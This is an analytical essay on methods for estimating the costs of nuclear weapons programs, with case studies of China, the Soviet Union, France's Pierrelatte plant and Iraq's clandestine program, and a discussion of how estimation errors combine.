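China published almost nothing useful about costs, so American analysts relied entirely on analogy. Taiwanese aircraft had photographed many of the installations. A reactor at Baotou looked very similar to G-1, a French reactor at Marcoule that had cost about $16 million, so the analysts priced the Chinese one at $15–20 million. Using such comparisons, they concluded that China had invested at least $500–600 million in nuclear facilities by late 1964, including what the Soviet Union had given it.

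Analysts estimated total cost from investment by assuming that construction made up about the same share of spending as in some Western programs, which gave a total of about $1 billion through 1964. Nearly half of the estimate therefore came from a ratio observed in other countries rather than from observations of China. Smith called the figures for China less precise than those for any other country. He was somewhat reassured that they were close to the $1.1 billion France had spent before its first test, but an estimate based partly on French prices would tend to resemble French costs.

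Barnett (1966) produced a much higher estimate in the same period, $2.5 billion. *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, a student essay at the US Army War College, listed the operations needed to make a bomb and priced each from its American equivalent. Part of the difference came from Barnett's assumption that China had built electromagnetic separators, possibly scattered among universities and industrial laboratories, although no one had reported any large facility of this kind. He included them because he did not think the diffusion plant at Lanzhou could have made enough highly enriched uranium in time for the 1964 test. He also deliberately set operating costs high to make up for research that he could not itemize.

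Barnett also collected other published estimates. One journalist called around $250 million the most common figure, while a writer in Taiwan put the cost at $1.5 billion or more. Morton Halperin, an American scholar, had written that the program probably cost China about 2 percent of its national product. Barnett pointed out that this could mean $700–900 million if Halperin meant one year's product, or about $6.8 billion if he meant 2 percent every year. The published estimates for the same program, made within a few years of each other, therefore differed at least tenfold.

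### Converting rubles into dollars

Analysts of the Soviet program began in the early 1950s with the documentary method, searching the state budget for nuclear spending, but had little success. They then turned to the mixed method. Former prisoners of war who had worked in or near the plants described them, as did German scientists whom the Soviet government had taken east in 1945. Analysts estimated construction costs from Soviet data on other factories, and electricity costs from known prices and the plants' estimated power use. They had no prices for much of the equipment, so contractors to the US Atomic Energy Commission used the descriptions to estimate its dollar cost in detail.

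To convert those dollars into rubles, analysts compared American and Soviet price lists for well over 100 goods and activities and found that no single exchange rate fitted them all. In 1955 prices, a dollar's worth of most equipment cost about 4 rubles. The figure was about 6 rubles for construction labor and materials, 10 for chemicals, 12 for uranium concentrate and 15 for electricity. Smith gave weighted averages of about 5 rubles per dollar for construction and equipment together and 10 for operating costs.

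By early 1961, analysts estimated that the program had cost about 100 billion rubles through mid-1960, with 40 billion for investment and 60 billion for operations. At Smith's average rates of 5 rubles per dollar for investment and 10 for operations, this equals $8 billion plus $6 billion, or $14 billion. Using 5 rubles per dollar throughout would give $20 billion, and using 10 would give $10 billion, so the exchange rate alone can change the total by a factor of two. Analysts later raised the estimate to 19 billion new rubles, or 190 billion old rubles, through mid-1965.

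The right exchange rate depends on what a program buys. A calutron program, for example, uses a great deal of electricity. Converting the Soviet electricity bill at 5 rubles per dollar would have made the power look three times as expensive as the same power in the United States. If an analyst then compared the program's total cost with that of a Western centrifuge plant, some of the apparent extra cost would come from the exchange rate.

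Barnett avoided exchange rates for the yuan by asking what else China could have bought. India had recently paid $65 million for a fertilizer plant on the world market. China's estimated nuclear spending would have bought 38 such plants, enough by his reckoning to meet the lowest estimate of its fertilizer needs. The comparison shows what the Chinese economy gave up, but it does not help readers compare the program with another country's.

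Converting costs correctly does not make two programs comparable. West Germany had spent about $850 million on nuclear work by the end of 1964, nearly as much as Smith's estimate for China, and had no weapons program. India had spent about a quarter as much as West Germany but already had every facility it needed to make material for a small arsenal.

Smith's treatment of Israel shows how an ordinary assumption can remove the cost of secrecy from an estimate. To estimate what Israel would pay for a plant to separate plutonium, analysts started with the cost India had published for its own plant. They adjusted the construction cost for Israeli wages and cement prices and assumed that Israel could buy the equipment at about the same price as India. That assumption is reasonable for an open purchase, but for a secret one it means that secrecy adds nothing to the price of the equipment, and no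 later step in the calculation would reveal the omission.

### Pierrelatte as a warning

Pierrelatte was a gaseous diffusion plant, and the United States had already built several. Smith compared it with early American facilities of roughly the same capacity, which had cost $500–600 million in the late 1940s, or $800–900 million adjusted for inflation. The official French estimate was 5,037 million francs, or $1,028 million, and unofficial estimates were about $1.2 billion or more. Smith concluded that Pierrelatte would cost 25 to 50 percent more than its American equivalent. His rounded figures allow a wider range of 14 to 50 percent, because the official French estimate is 14 percent above the highest American figure and $1.2 billion is 50 percent above the lowest.

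Neither country was hiding its plant from inspectors. If Pierrelatte had been covert, an analyst who used the American plant to estimate the cost of an open one would have calculated a concealment premium of up to 50 percent. That is as large as the premium for splitting one plant into four under the usual scaling rule. Smith's comparison also favored France because it ignored the savings that newer technology would have brought. He thought the gap would have been much wider if measured against what the United States would have paid in the 1960s.

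The estimate had also grown rapidly. Henry Dorey, who reported on military spending for the Assemblée nationale's finance committee, listed the official figures for building, developing and starting up the plant.

| Year of estimate | Expected cost (millions of new francs) | Multiple of the 1959 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1,250 | 1.0 |
| 1960 | 1,750 | 1.4 |
| 1961 | 3,850 | 3.1 |
| 1962 | 4,536 | 3.6 |

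The 1962 figure did not include a possible further 15 percent rise in research and construction costs. An analyst whose latest document was the 1959 estimate would have had an authentic official figure that was about a quarter of the eventual figure.

Dorey gave several reasons for the cost. The plant had to meet laboratory standards on an industrial scale, and he thought hurried work was making it very expensive. France was also building alone. Until 1956 the United States refused to export enriched uranium, and afterwards it attached strict controls to its exports. France then tried to organize a joint European plant, but the talks failed, which Dorey attributed partly to American pressure on the other governments. A covert program faces all these problems too, so finding them in its history does not show that secrecy raised its costs.

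Such overruns also happened outside nuclear work. In the same debate, the committee's general rapporteur, Marc Jacquet, noted that the estimate for the Mont Blanc road tunnel, which was not a secret project, had nearly tripled, from 50 million francs to 140 million. He said that poor foresight, changes of plan and badly designed price adjustments could all cause such increases, and that officials sometimes underestimated costs on purpose.

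### Equipment lists, headcounts and inventories

To make an engineering estimate, an analyst lists a plant's machines, pipes, buildings and power supplies, multiplies each quantity by a price, and adds the cost of installation. The American contractors estimated the cost of the Soviet plants this way. The method can be accurate for a plant whose design is known, but it usually leaves out the cost of developing the design. Barnett noted that the United States had spent $26 million on developing a way to extract uranium metal from ore concentrate, which would not appear in a list of the extraction equipment. The estimate also omits machines that a state built, tested and abandoned, unless someone finds a record of them.

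A headcount estimate multiplies the average number of staff by the length of the program and the yearly cost of each worker. Staff may be easier to count than money, because former employees can describe the size of their departments. The American analysts used partial staff figures from Soviet research centers to replace an earlier guess based on American spending patterns. Some headcounts, though, include everyone who ever worked on a program. About 1,000 people worked on South Africa's secret weapons over the life of the program, but reportedly no more than 300 at once, so using the total in the calculation would overstate the program's labor more than threefold.

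Analysts also have to adjust wages for productivity. Soviet industrial workers earned about 4 or 5 rubles for every dollar an American earned, and analysts assumed they were half as productive. The labor for a given job would therefore have cost 8 to 10 rubles for every dollar it cost in the United States. Wages also understate the burden on a poor country with few nuclear engineers, because the state loses the other work they could have done. Smith argued that a dollar total could not measure the strain on China's scarce technical talent.

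Once a program has ended, inspectors can draw up an inventory if the government lets them in or can no longer keep them out. They count what is left, read purchase records and question the staff. The inventory lists quantities, which an analyst then has to price. If invoices survive, the analyst can measure the procurement markup directly by comparing them with ordinary catalog prices, which isn't possible when estimating from a distance. However, buildings may have been bombed and equipment removed, and former officials may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what they did.

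| Method | Access it needs | What it measures best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | Budgets, contracts and other state records | Burden on the economy | Spending under other headings |
| Analog | Photographs or descriptions that identify each plant | Approximate size | Local prices, inexperience and costs of secrecy |
| Equipment list | Detailed plant designs and a price list | Cost of building a known plant | Research, failed designs and undiscovered plants |
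| Headcount | Staff numbers over time, pay and productivity | Labor | Equipment, materials and outside contractors |
| Inventory | Entry to the sites, surviving records and staff | What the state actually built | Destroyed or removed equipment, and prices if invoices are lost |

### How errors combine

In the earlier example, a covert program estimated at $300 million and an open counterfactual estimated at $200 million give a premium of 50 percent. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the covert program may have cost anywhere from $200 million to $450 million, and the open one could have cost anywhere from $133 million to $300 million. The ratio of covert to open cost could then be as low as 0.67 (200 ÷ 300) or as high as about 3.4 (450 ÷ 133), so the premium could be anywhere from minus 33 percent to plus 238 percent.

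In the worst case the two errors multiply, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Both estimates are unlikely to be at opposite extremes at once. If the errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true cost, statisticians combine them on a logarithmic scale:

uncertainty factor of the ratio = exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 1.77

The table applies both factors to several estimated ratios of covert to open cost.

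| Estimated ratio | Estimated premium | Range if errors are independent | Range in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | −38% to 95% | −51% to 148% |
| 1.5 | 50% | −15% to 166% | −33% to 238% |
| 3 | 200% | 69% to 432% | 33% to 575% |
| 10 | 900% | 464% to 1,674% | 344% to 2,150% |

With independent errors of this size, an analyst cannot distinguish an estimated premium below about 77 percent from zero. A tenfold ratio is clearly too large to be chance error, whatever caused it.

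Assuming an error of a factor of 1.5 is not especially pessimistic. Smith's and Barnett's totals for China differ by a factor of 2.5, so if the true figure was their geometric mean, each was wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The open program's cost can also be uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment reported that American appropriations for nuclear weapons and related programs in fiscal 2008 were "at least $52.4 billion", a total that excluded classified programs and relied partly on estimates. Schwartz, in *Unaccountable*, attributed such gaps to a lack of transparency in the American budget.

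The premium would be hard to measure even with much better data, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the analyst knew both costs to within 20 percent, the estimates would be $300 million, give or take $60 million, for the covert program and $200 million, give or take $40 million, for the open one. Independent errors combine as √(60² + 40²), or about 72, so the estimated premium would be $100 million, give or take $72 million, an error of 72 percent.

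Errors that affect both totals equally do less harm. If an analyst prices both programs with the same exchange rate, and it is 30 percent too high, the error cancels when one total is divided by the other. This is another reason to compare a state's hidden plant with one of its own open plants, and to estimate both by the same method. A total estimated from documents for one country and a total estimated from analogs for another share few errors, so few cancel.

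Analysts can also add up the costs of secrecy one by one instead of subtracting totals. Suppose an analyst can identify $100 million of such costs, including smugglers' markups and a decoy plant, and knows this sum to within a factor of 1.5. If the open program's cost is equally uncertain, the premium lies between 22 and 113 percent even in the worst case, a much narrower range than subtraction gives. But the sum includes only what someone has identified as a cost of secrecy. That rarely includes repeated work, uncorrected mistakes or delay, so the estimate is more precise but probably too low.

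## What Iraq spent and how many people it employed

Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War forced Iraq to let inspectors into its nuclear sites. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, reports that the IAEA had sent 34 teams by July 1997, which carried out 573 inspections. The teams listed buildings, machines and materials in detail, but their job was to find and dismantle a weapons program, not to audit it. The best-known estimate of the program's cost, $5–10 billion, was published in July 1992, little more than a year after the inspections began.

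### From Osirak to the Gulf War

Iraq first planned to make its bombs from plutonium. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) describes the plan, which Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the program, says he wrote. The plan was for Iraq to buy a complete set of civilian plants abroad, with training for its staff, and then either defeat the inspections or build secret copies. France sold it the 40-megawatt Osirak reactor in 1976, and Italy supplied a fuel plant and a laboratory suited to research on reprocessing. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating.

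Iraq spent about four years trying to buy another reactor. It then tried to build one itself, but put the project on hold in the late 1980s, when enrichment looked more promising. A study finished in 1981 had ranked calutrons first and gaseous diffusion second, and had judged centrifuges too difficult. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the enrichment work, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack, according to David Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Albright had taken part in the inspections. Iraqi planners knew that calutrons would need long research, a lot of money and a large workforce.

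Work on calutrons began at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, where one first separated uranium in January 1986. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to construct the buildings for a production plant at Tarmiya, north of the city. The plant was to hold 70 large calutrons and 20 small ones, and Iraq hoped they would produce 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Late in 1987 Iraq decided to build a copy of the plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad, using only Iraqi builders. By January 1991 it had installed eight large calutrons at Tarmiya and none at Ash Sharqat, where construction was 80 to 90 percent complete.

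The calutrons worked badly. In their best month, November 1990, the eight at Tarmiya produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, roughly a twentieth of what their design called for. In all, the calutrons at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya produced about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium and almost nothing that could be used in a weapon.

According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq's gaseous diffusion program occupied three large buildings at Tuwaitha from 1982 until mid-1987 but made little progress. The diffusion group then moved to Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, and took up centrifuges. Inspectors considered the extensive help it received from German experts the key to its progress. At the time of the war, the group was a few years from running its planned plant of 1,000 centrifuges, which would have made 10 kilograms of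 weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq also worked on chemical and laser enrichment, bringing the number of methods to at least five.

Iraq has stated that it formally decided to build weapons in 1988 and wanted the first by the summer of 1991. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and make a bomb within six months. The work was several months behind when allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. The IAEA learned of this scheme only in August 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister who had supervised the program.

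Iraq acquired a good deal of material and equipment for its money, but no bomb. It declared 539 tons of uranium, including 168 tons it had extracted from phosphoric acid. It also listed about 100 tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for centrifuges, and more than 400 tons of aluminum alloy. The IAEA blew up more than 50,000 square meters of floor space and destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 items of equipment, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from the agency's reports. Those figures leave out a large part of the program. Iraq estimated that the war had destroyed 60 percent of the facilities on its list of losses before any inspector arrived.

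### Where the $5–10 billion comes from

In "Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program" (*Physics Today*, 1992), Jay Davis and David Kay wrote that the equipment and personnel Iraq deployed between 1981 and 1991 may have had a total value "on the order of" $5–10 billion. They estimated that the program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Kay had been deputy leader of the IAEA team in Iraq.

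The value of what a program deploys can differ from what the state spent on it. A ministry can lend the program machine tools that it bought to make artillery, and those tools have value even though the nuclear budget never paid for them. The wording suggests an inventory estimate. In their abstract, Davis and Kay don't state the prices they used or how the total divides between equipment and people. They also don't present the total as very precise, since they introduce it with "may be" and the top of their range is twice the bottom.

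The first source they cite is Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991. The record of the hearing, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear proliferation* (1991), consists mainly of statements by Kay and by Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA. Kay said it was overwhelmingly clear that Iraq had run a secret weapons program of considerable breadth. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq* reported that he told the senators about bulldozed buildings, serial numbers filed off equipment and suppliers in every region of the world. The article gives no figure for cost or staff. The missing serial numbers would have made the equipment harder to price, because inspectors need to identify a machine to match it to an invoice.

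NTI gives the same $5–10 billion figure, but only for what Iraq spent exploring methods of uranium enrichment. It attributes the figure to an earlier statement, the testimony that Thomas Pickering, the US ambassador to the United Nations, gave to a House committee on 18 July 1991. *Aid to Iraq Must Be Controlled Externally, Says US* (Gomez, 1991), a US Information Agency report on that hearing, does not mention a cost, so the attribution remains unconfirmed. If Pickering did give the figure, it was a very early guess, because Iraq had issued a fuller but still incomplete declaration only eleven days before, and inspectors did not seize their main cache of documents until September and October.

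The $5 billion figure, if applied to enrichment alone, also fits poorly with Albright's estimate that all five enrichment methods cost "more than $1 billion". His estimate doesn't rule out $5 billion, but he would probably have given a higher minimum if he had believed the cost was that high. The whole program could still have cost well above $1 billion, because the total would include uranium mining and processing, weapon design and the work on plutonium. The Office of Technology Assessment stated that Iraq spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a $200 million minimal program, which implies a third figure of $2–4 billion.

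### Later counts

The organizations with the best access to Iraq's records published the least about the program's cost. In its 1997 summary, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted more than 3,000 procurement transactions and 1,572 technical reports but gave no total for cost or staff. Iraqi officials had written much of the underlying declaration from memory because the IAEA had taken their documents. The overview in the IAEA's October 1997 consolidated report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1997) lists the program's technical elements, such as research on enrichment and uranium metallurgy, but not their costs.

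*Interlinks between Iraq's Weapons Programmes*, a chapter in a 2007 compendium from UNMOVIC, a later UN inspection commission, compares the funding of Iraq's missile, chemical and biological programs, but not its nuclear program. For staff numbers, it relies on the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, which had concluded that the nuclear program comprised "several thousand staff".

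| Source | Date | Figure | What it includes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering, as cited by NTI | July 1991 | $5–10 billion | Uranium enrichment | Unconfirmed; the press report of the hearing has no cost figure |
| CIA document cited by NTI | August 1991 | About 7,000 people | Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons organization PC-3, late 1980s | Intelligence estimate |
| Davis and Kay | July 1992 | $5–10 billion; 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | Equipment and personnel, 1981–91 | Estimate published after the first inspections; no breakdown in the abstract |
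| CIA testimony cited by Albright | 1993 | More than 7,000 scientists and technicians | Nuclear staff probably still in Iraq | Intelligence estimate |
| Albright | 1997 | More than $1 billion | At least five enrichment methods | Study drawing on Iraqi documents, IAEA reports and interviews |
| Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate | September 1997 | No total | Lists of buildings, equipment and materials | Iraq's declarations |
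| IAEA report issued by the United Nations | October 1997 | No total in its overview | Technical elements of the program | Inspections and Iraqi declarations |
| Albright and Hamza | October 1998 | No total | History of the program and its prospects | Hamza's experience and Albright's inspection work |
| UNMOVIC | 2007 | No nuclear cost; "several thousand staff" | Nuclear program as a whole | Iraq Survey Group |

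Iraq's silence about money doesn't prove that it was hiding its spending, since the Security Council wanted to know about materials and equipment. But the Iraqi government was generally an unreliable source. In the same 1997 document, it claimed that it had never had a strategy of concealment, although inspectors had photographed a convoy carrying calutron equipment out of the back of a military camp while guards held them at the front gate.

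### Seven thousand scientists, or seven thousand people

The number 7,000 appears three times in the table with three different meanings. Davis and Kay used it for scientists, the CIA in 1993 for scientists and technicians, and the CIA document of August 1991, as NTI reports it, for the combined manpower of the two main nuclear organizations. The three sources may well have repeated a single estimate under different labels, so their agreement is weak confirmation and does not settle whether the program had 7,000 people or 27,000.

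Iraq's chemical weapons program gives some idea of how many scientists to expect. UNMOVIC estimated that 1,500 to 2,000 people were directly involved in it, including about 60 with doctorates, 200 engineers and 600 technicians. Engineers and people with doctorates thus made up 13 to 17 percent. With the same mix, a nuclear staff of 7,000 would have included roughly 900 to 1,200 scientists and engineers, and a staff of 27,000 roughly 3,500 to 4,700. A nuclear program does more research, so its share was probably higher, but 7,000 scientists in the strict sense still looks like too many. Albright's account also suggests a lower number. Tarmiya was already short of trained personnel with only eight large machines installed, and Iraq gave up its plan to equip both plants at once partly because it could not train enough people. He thought there were only a few hundred key individuals.

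The figure of 20,000 workers is more plausible if it includes people outside the nuclear organizations. NTI counts ten major nuclear installations and more than 20 factories and state industrial establishments that made equipment or materials for them. FAS's *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)*, a list of the weapons program's sub-projects, includes a works that made calutron components and two plants that supplied liquid nitrogen, one for each calutron site. A count of the whole effort would include these workers and the builders at Ash Sharqat, but someone counting only the staff of PC-3 and the Atomic Energy Commission could leave out most of them and arrive at 7,000.

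Davis and Kay may also have counted everyone who ever worked on the program, in which case fewer people worked on it at any one time, as in South Africa. It is unclear whether they included the Yugoslav firm's crews at Tarmiya.

### Dividing shared factories and converting dinars

Like the French sites that served both power stations and bombs, many Iraqi sites had more than one use. Iraq's own list of the destroyed facilities of its "former nuclear program" includes two research reactors under IAEA safeguards, laboratories for making radioactive isotopes and a waste treatment plant. An analyst who adds up the cost of everything on the list will therefore include civilian research. Leaving out every declared building would omit some of the weapons work, because Iraq used the research reactor it bought from the Soviet Union to make small amounts of plutonium for its secret program.

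The overlap with military industry is a larger problem. By the late 1980s a single ministry, under Hussein Kamel, controlled more than 100 factories, establishments and research centers, about 35 of them directly involved in military work. The state construction company Al Fao built sites for the chemical, biological and missile programs and also worked on nuclear facilities. UNMOVIC considered it "almost impossible" to determine the exact costs of the three programs it studied, because many companies worked on each at various times and some sites with civilian uses also supported weapons work. The same difficulty applies to the nuclear program.

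The exchange rate matters for Iraq as it did for the Soviet Union. In its comparison, UNMOVIC assumed that one dinar was worth three dollars. If the unofficial rate were only one dollar, local costs would be a third as large in dollars. The rate matters most for salaries and for sites such as Ash Sharqat, which Iraqis built by themselves, and it doesn't affect contracts priced in dollars.

### How far to trust the witnesses

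Hamza's account of the program is disputed, but Albright also drew on what Jafar and other Iraqi officials told inspectors. Hamza and Albright wrote that Iraqi teams had expected the Osirak reactor to make about 5 to 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, but Iraq declared that its scientists had calculated a maximum of 2 kilograms. Unofficial French estimates were about twice Iraq's figure, and Israeli estimates about four times. Neither Iraq nor Israel was a neutral source, because Iraq wanted to appear harmless and Israel wanted to justify its air strike.

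The documents support Hamza on another point. In 1989 one small machine at Tuwaitha suddenly produced a few grams of highly enriched uranium, after which Iraq made no more. Hamza said that managers had done this to quiet criticism of the calutron program, which was late and struggling, and Albright found his explanation consistent with the detailed production records. The dispute over Hamza has little effect on the cost estimates. He gave no total in his article with Albright, and Davis and Kay published their total three years before Kamel's defection led Iraq to hand over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

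That timing is a better reason for caution about Davis and Kay than anything Hamza said. In 1992 they judged that the calutron plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright, who analyzed the monthly progress reports, concluded that Iraq could not have had 15 kilograms before 1992 with enriched feed or mid-1993 with natural uranium, and probably would have needed at least another year or two. Early inspectors had assumed that the machines would run as designed. The cost estimate dates from the same early period. It could be too low, because Iraq was still hiding the extent of foreign help and part of its weapon design work, or too high, if it counted shared or half-finished plants at full value.

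### What labor could have cost

Headcount can help estimate whether paying a staff of this size would account for much of the money. Because there is no reliable figure for what Iraq paid these people, the table uses trial values of 100 and 300 dinars a month over ten years, converted at UNMOVIC's rate of three dollars per dinar. The last column gives the average monthly pay at which labor alone would have cost $5 billion.

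| Workforce over ten years | Years of work | Cost at 100 dinars a month | Cost at 300 dinars a month | Monthly pay needed to reach $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 throughout | 70,000 | $0.25 billion | $0.76 billion | 1,984 dinars |
| Steady growth from zero to 27,000 | 135,000 | $0.49 billion | $1.46 billion | 1,029 dinars |
| 27,000 throughout | 270,000 | $0.97 billion | $2.92 billion | 514 dinars |

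The middle row is the most realistic for Davis and Kay's headcount, because Iraq did not begin its first production plant until 1987. In that row, labor would have cost at most about $1.5 billion within the trial range, which is 29 percent of $5 billion or 15 percent of $10 billion. At one dollar per dinar, the shares fall to 10 and 5 percent. For salaries alone to reach $5 billion, the bottom of Davis and Kay's range, pay would have to be more than three times the higher trial value.

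Equipment, construction and materials would then have to account for at least $3.5 billion, and the contracts Albright describes add up to far less. The Yugoslav contract at Tarmiya was worth about $110 million, and Iraq set aside another $55 million for the chemical buildings and power supply. If Ash Sharqat cost the same, the two sites together cost $330 million without the calutrons, which is less than 7 percent of $5 billion. Spread over the 3,000 or so purchases that Iraq reported, $3.5 billion would average nearly $1.2 million each. The Tarmiya contract, one of the largest known, would account for less than $40,000 of that average. Some of the money must have gone to Iraqi factories and builders outside those purchases, but a $5 billion total would still include a great deal of spending that these records do not identify.

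Davis and Kay may also have priced Iraqi labor at something like American rates. At $20,000 to $35,000 per person per year, labor alone for 27,000 people over ten years would cost $5.4–9.5 billion, almost exactly their range. Nothing in their abstract shows that they did this, and they describe the total as including equipment. But an estimate based on the wrong wage could easily include billions of dollars that Iraq never spent. Known contracts and plausible payrolls add up to much less than $5 billion, so that figure is better treated as a high estimate of Iraq's actual spending than as a minimum.

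## How much of Iraq's spending can be attributed to secrecy

In a December 1993 paper, the Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of clandestine programs in general at 10 to 50 times the $200 million cost of a minimal open program. Iraq's reported spending of $5–10 billion falls within that range. The office said that steps to keep a program hidden could "add considerably" to the cost, but it gave no figure for them and did not conclude that secrecy had multiplied Iraq's costs by ten or more.

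### What the multipliers mean in dollars

In the summary chapter of that paper, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Iraq spent 10 to 20 times the cost of the minimal program, or $2–4 billion. In the chapter on nuclear weapons, it gave a figure of over 20 times, or more than $4 billion. Davis and Kay's estimate of $5–10 billion, whose basis is uncertain, would be 25 to 50 times the cost of the minimal program.

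Other estimates from the period are higher. In a talk seven months after his article with Davis appeared, Kay (1993) put the total at $7–12 billion without explaining the increase. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that Iraq had spent as much as $8 billion on calutrons alone.

| Estimate | Multiple of $200 million | Cost |
|---|---|---|
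| Office of Technology Assessment, any larger clandestine program | 10–50 | $2–10 billion |
| Office of Technology Assessment, Iraq, summary chapter | 10–20 | $2–4 billion |
| Office of Technology Assessment, Iraq, nuclear chapter | Over 20 | Over $4 billion |
| Davis and Kay | 25–50 | $5–10 billion |
| Kay | 35–60 | $7–12 billion |
| *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, calutrons only | Up to 40 | Up to $8 billion |
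| Albright, enrichment only | More than 5 | More than $1 billion |

These estimates are not independent. The Office of Technology Assessment listed Kay as a reviewer of its paper and cited conversations with him. The top of its general range, 50 times $200 million, equals the $10 billion at the top of his and Davis's range. The office also mentioned costs "upwards of $10 billion" just after describing Iraq's twin calutron sites. It may have taken the general range largely from Iraq. If so, Iraq's place within that range is not independent support for either estimate.

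The baseline is also uncertain, since $200 million is a round number within the $120–300 million range that the office itemized for a small plutonium program. Dividing $5–10 billion by the ends of that range gives a multiplier from 17 to 83. The office called its itemized baseline "unrealistically low" because few countries would start such a program in the open.

### Separating secrecy from the other causes

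The general range covers several differences besides secrecy. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a full-scale program can cost 10 to 50 times as much as a small one, "especially if clandestine and lacking outside nuclear-weapon expertise". The word "especially" implies that a full-scale program could cost much more even without secrecy. The small program in this comparison makes only one or two bombs and either works mostly in the open or has foreign technical help. The $200 million baseline also assumes no international controls, so the multiplier includes whatever embargoes added to the cost.

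Secrecy was also only one of the causes that the office named for Iraq's spending. A rough calculation can show how much its share depends on the others and on inexperience:

remainder = total multiplier ÷ (output factor × methods factor × inexperience factor)

The factors below are illustrative assumptions, not findings by inspectors or the office. For output, Davis and Kay thought Tarmiya could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, so two such plants could have supplied up to four. Under the usual scaling rule, with *n* = 0.7, four times the output costs about 2.6 times as much. The methods factor accounts for money spent on parallel routes to the same material. An inexperience factor of 2 has some support, since the office reported one estimate that ordinary practical difficulties could double the cost of a large plutonium reactor.

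| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total multiplier | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Larger output | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Parallel methods | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Inexperience | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Remainder | 0.6 | 2.4 | 11 |
| Premium if secrecy caused the whole remainder | −36% | 140% | About 1,000% |

All three cases use values that a reasonable analyst could defend. In the low case, the hidden program appears to cost less than an open one, probably because the other factors are too large for so small a total. In the middle case, secrecy would have made the program 2.4 times as expensive. In the high case, secrecy would be by far the largest cause of the spending.

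Even the middle case is imprecise. If the total and each of the three factors could independently be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the remainder could be from about 1.1 to 5.4, which implies a premium of 7 to 440 percent. The remainder also includes everything the formula omits, such as embargoes, bad management and mistakes in valuing the plants.

Evidence about the program can narrow some of the factors. The methods factor is probably below 2. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, which draws mainly on UN inspectors' findings, laser enrichment had a low priority and chemical enrichment never left the laboratory. Iraq intended the chemical process to supply slightly enriched uranium to the calutrons, its main method, so the process was partly a first step rather than an alternative. If calutrons took $8 billion of a $10 billion total, the methods factor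 would be only 1.25, and the remainder in the middle case would rise from 2.4 to 3.8.

Comparing costs for a single plant avoids the problem of parallel methods. The Davis and Kay article gives an estimated cost of $2–3 billion for the Tarmiya complex. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a calutron plant producing 15 kilograms a year, the low end of Tarmiya's intended output, would cost at least $200 million. Tarmiya would therefore have cost 10 to 15 times the minimum. If its designers expected 30 kilograms a year, the multiple falls to between 5 and 8, assuming that a calutron plant's cost rises almost in proportion to its output (*n* = 0.93).

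The known contracts do not support an estimate of $2–3 billion. The Yugoslav construction contract and the money set aside for chemical buildings and power supply came to about $165 million. For the total to reach the estimate, the 90 planned calutrons would have had to cost about $20–32 million each. The estimate may include years of development at Tuwaitha or apply American prices to Iraqi work. It may also be a forecast, because Davis and Kay described what the complex was being built for, and Iraq had installed only eight of the 70 large machines.

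This affects the estimate for the whole program because, at $2–3 billion each, Tarmiya and its copy at Ash Sharqat would account for $4–6 billion, most of the total at the middle of Davis and Kay's range. If Davis and Kay valued both plants as if they were complete, their total includes many calutrons that Iraq never installed, and part of the remainder was never spent.

### Why Iraq chose calutrons

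There is direct evidence that secrecy influenced Iraq's choice of enrichment method. Davis and Kay report that Iraqi officials told inspectors they had decided against gaseous diffusion partly because they could not buy the supplies without attracting attention. Calutron parts were ordinary goods by comparison, and foreign experts had dismissed the method. Even after inspectors began to understand the program, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on calutrons.

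Iraq also had reasons other than secrecy to choose calutrons. Electricity was cheap, and much of the country's hydroelectric capacity stood idle for long periods. Jafar, who ran the enrichment work, said the government expected enrichment to train people and build industries useful elsewhere. The technology was also familiar. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) explains that governments had declassified essentially all the information about it since the Second World War, and that physics laboratories used the same magnets, ion sources and vacuum equipment. The paper describes centrifuges as easier to conceal but somewhat more sophisticated.

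Gsponer, a physicist, says he learned at the CERN laboratory in Geneva in 1979 that Iraq was interested in an industrial-scale calutron plant. If he is right, the interest began two years before Israel bombed Osirak, when Iraq still hoped to get plutonium from that reactor, and the attack only made calutrons more important.

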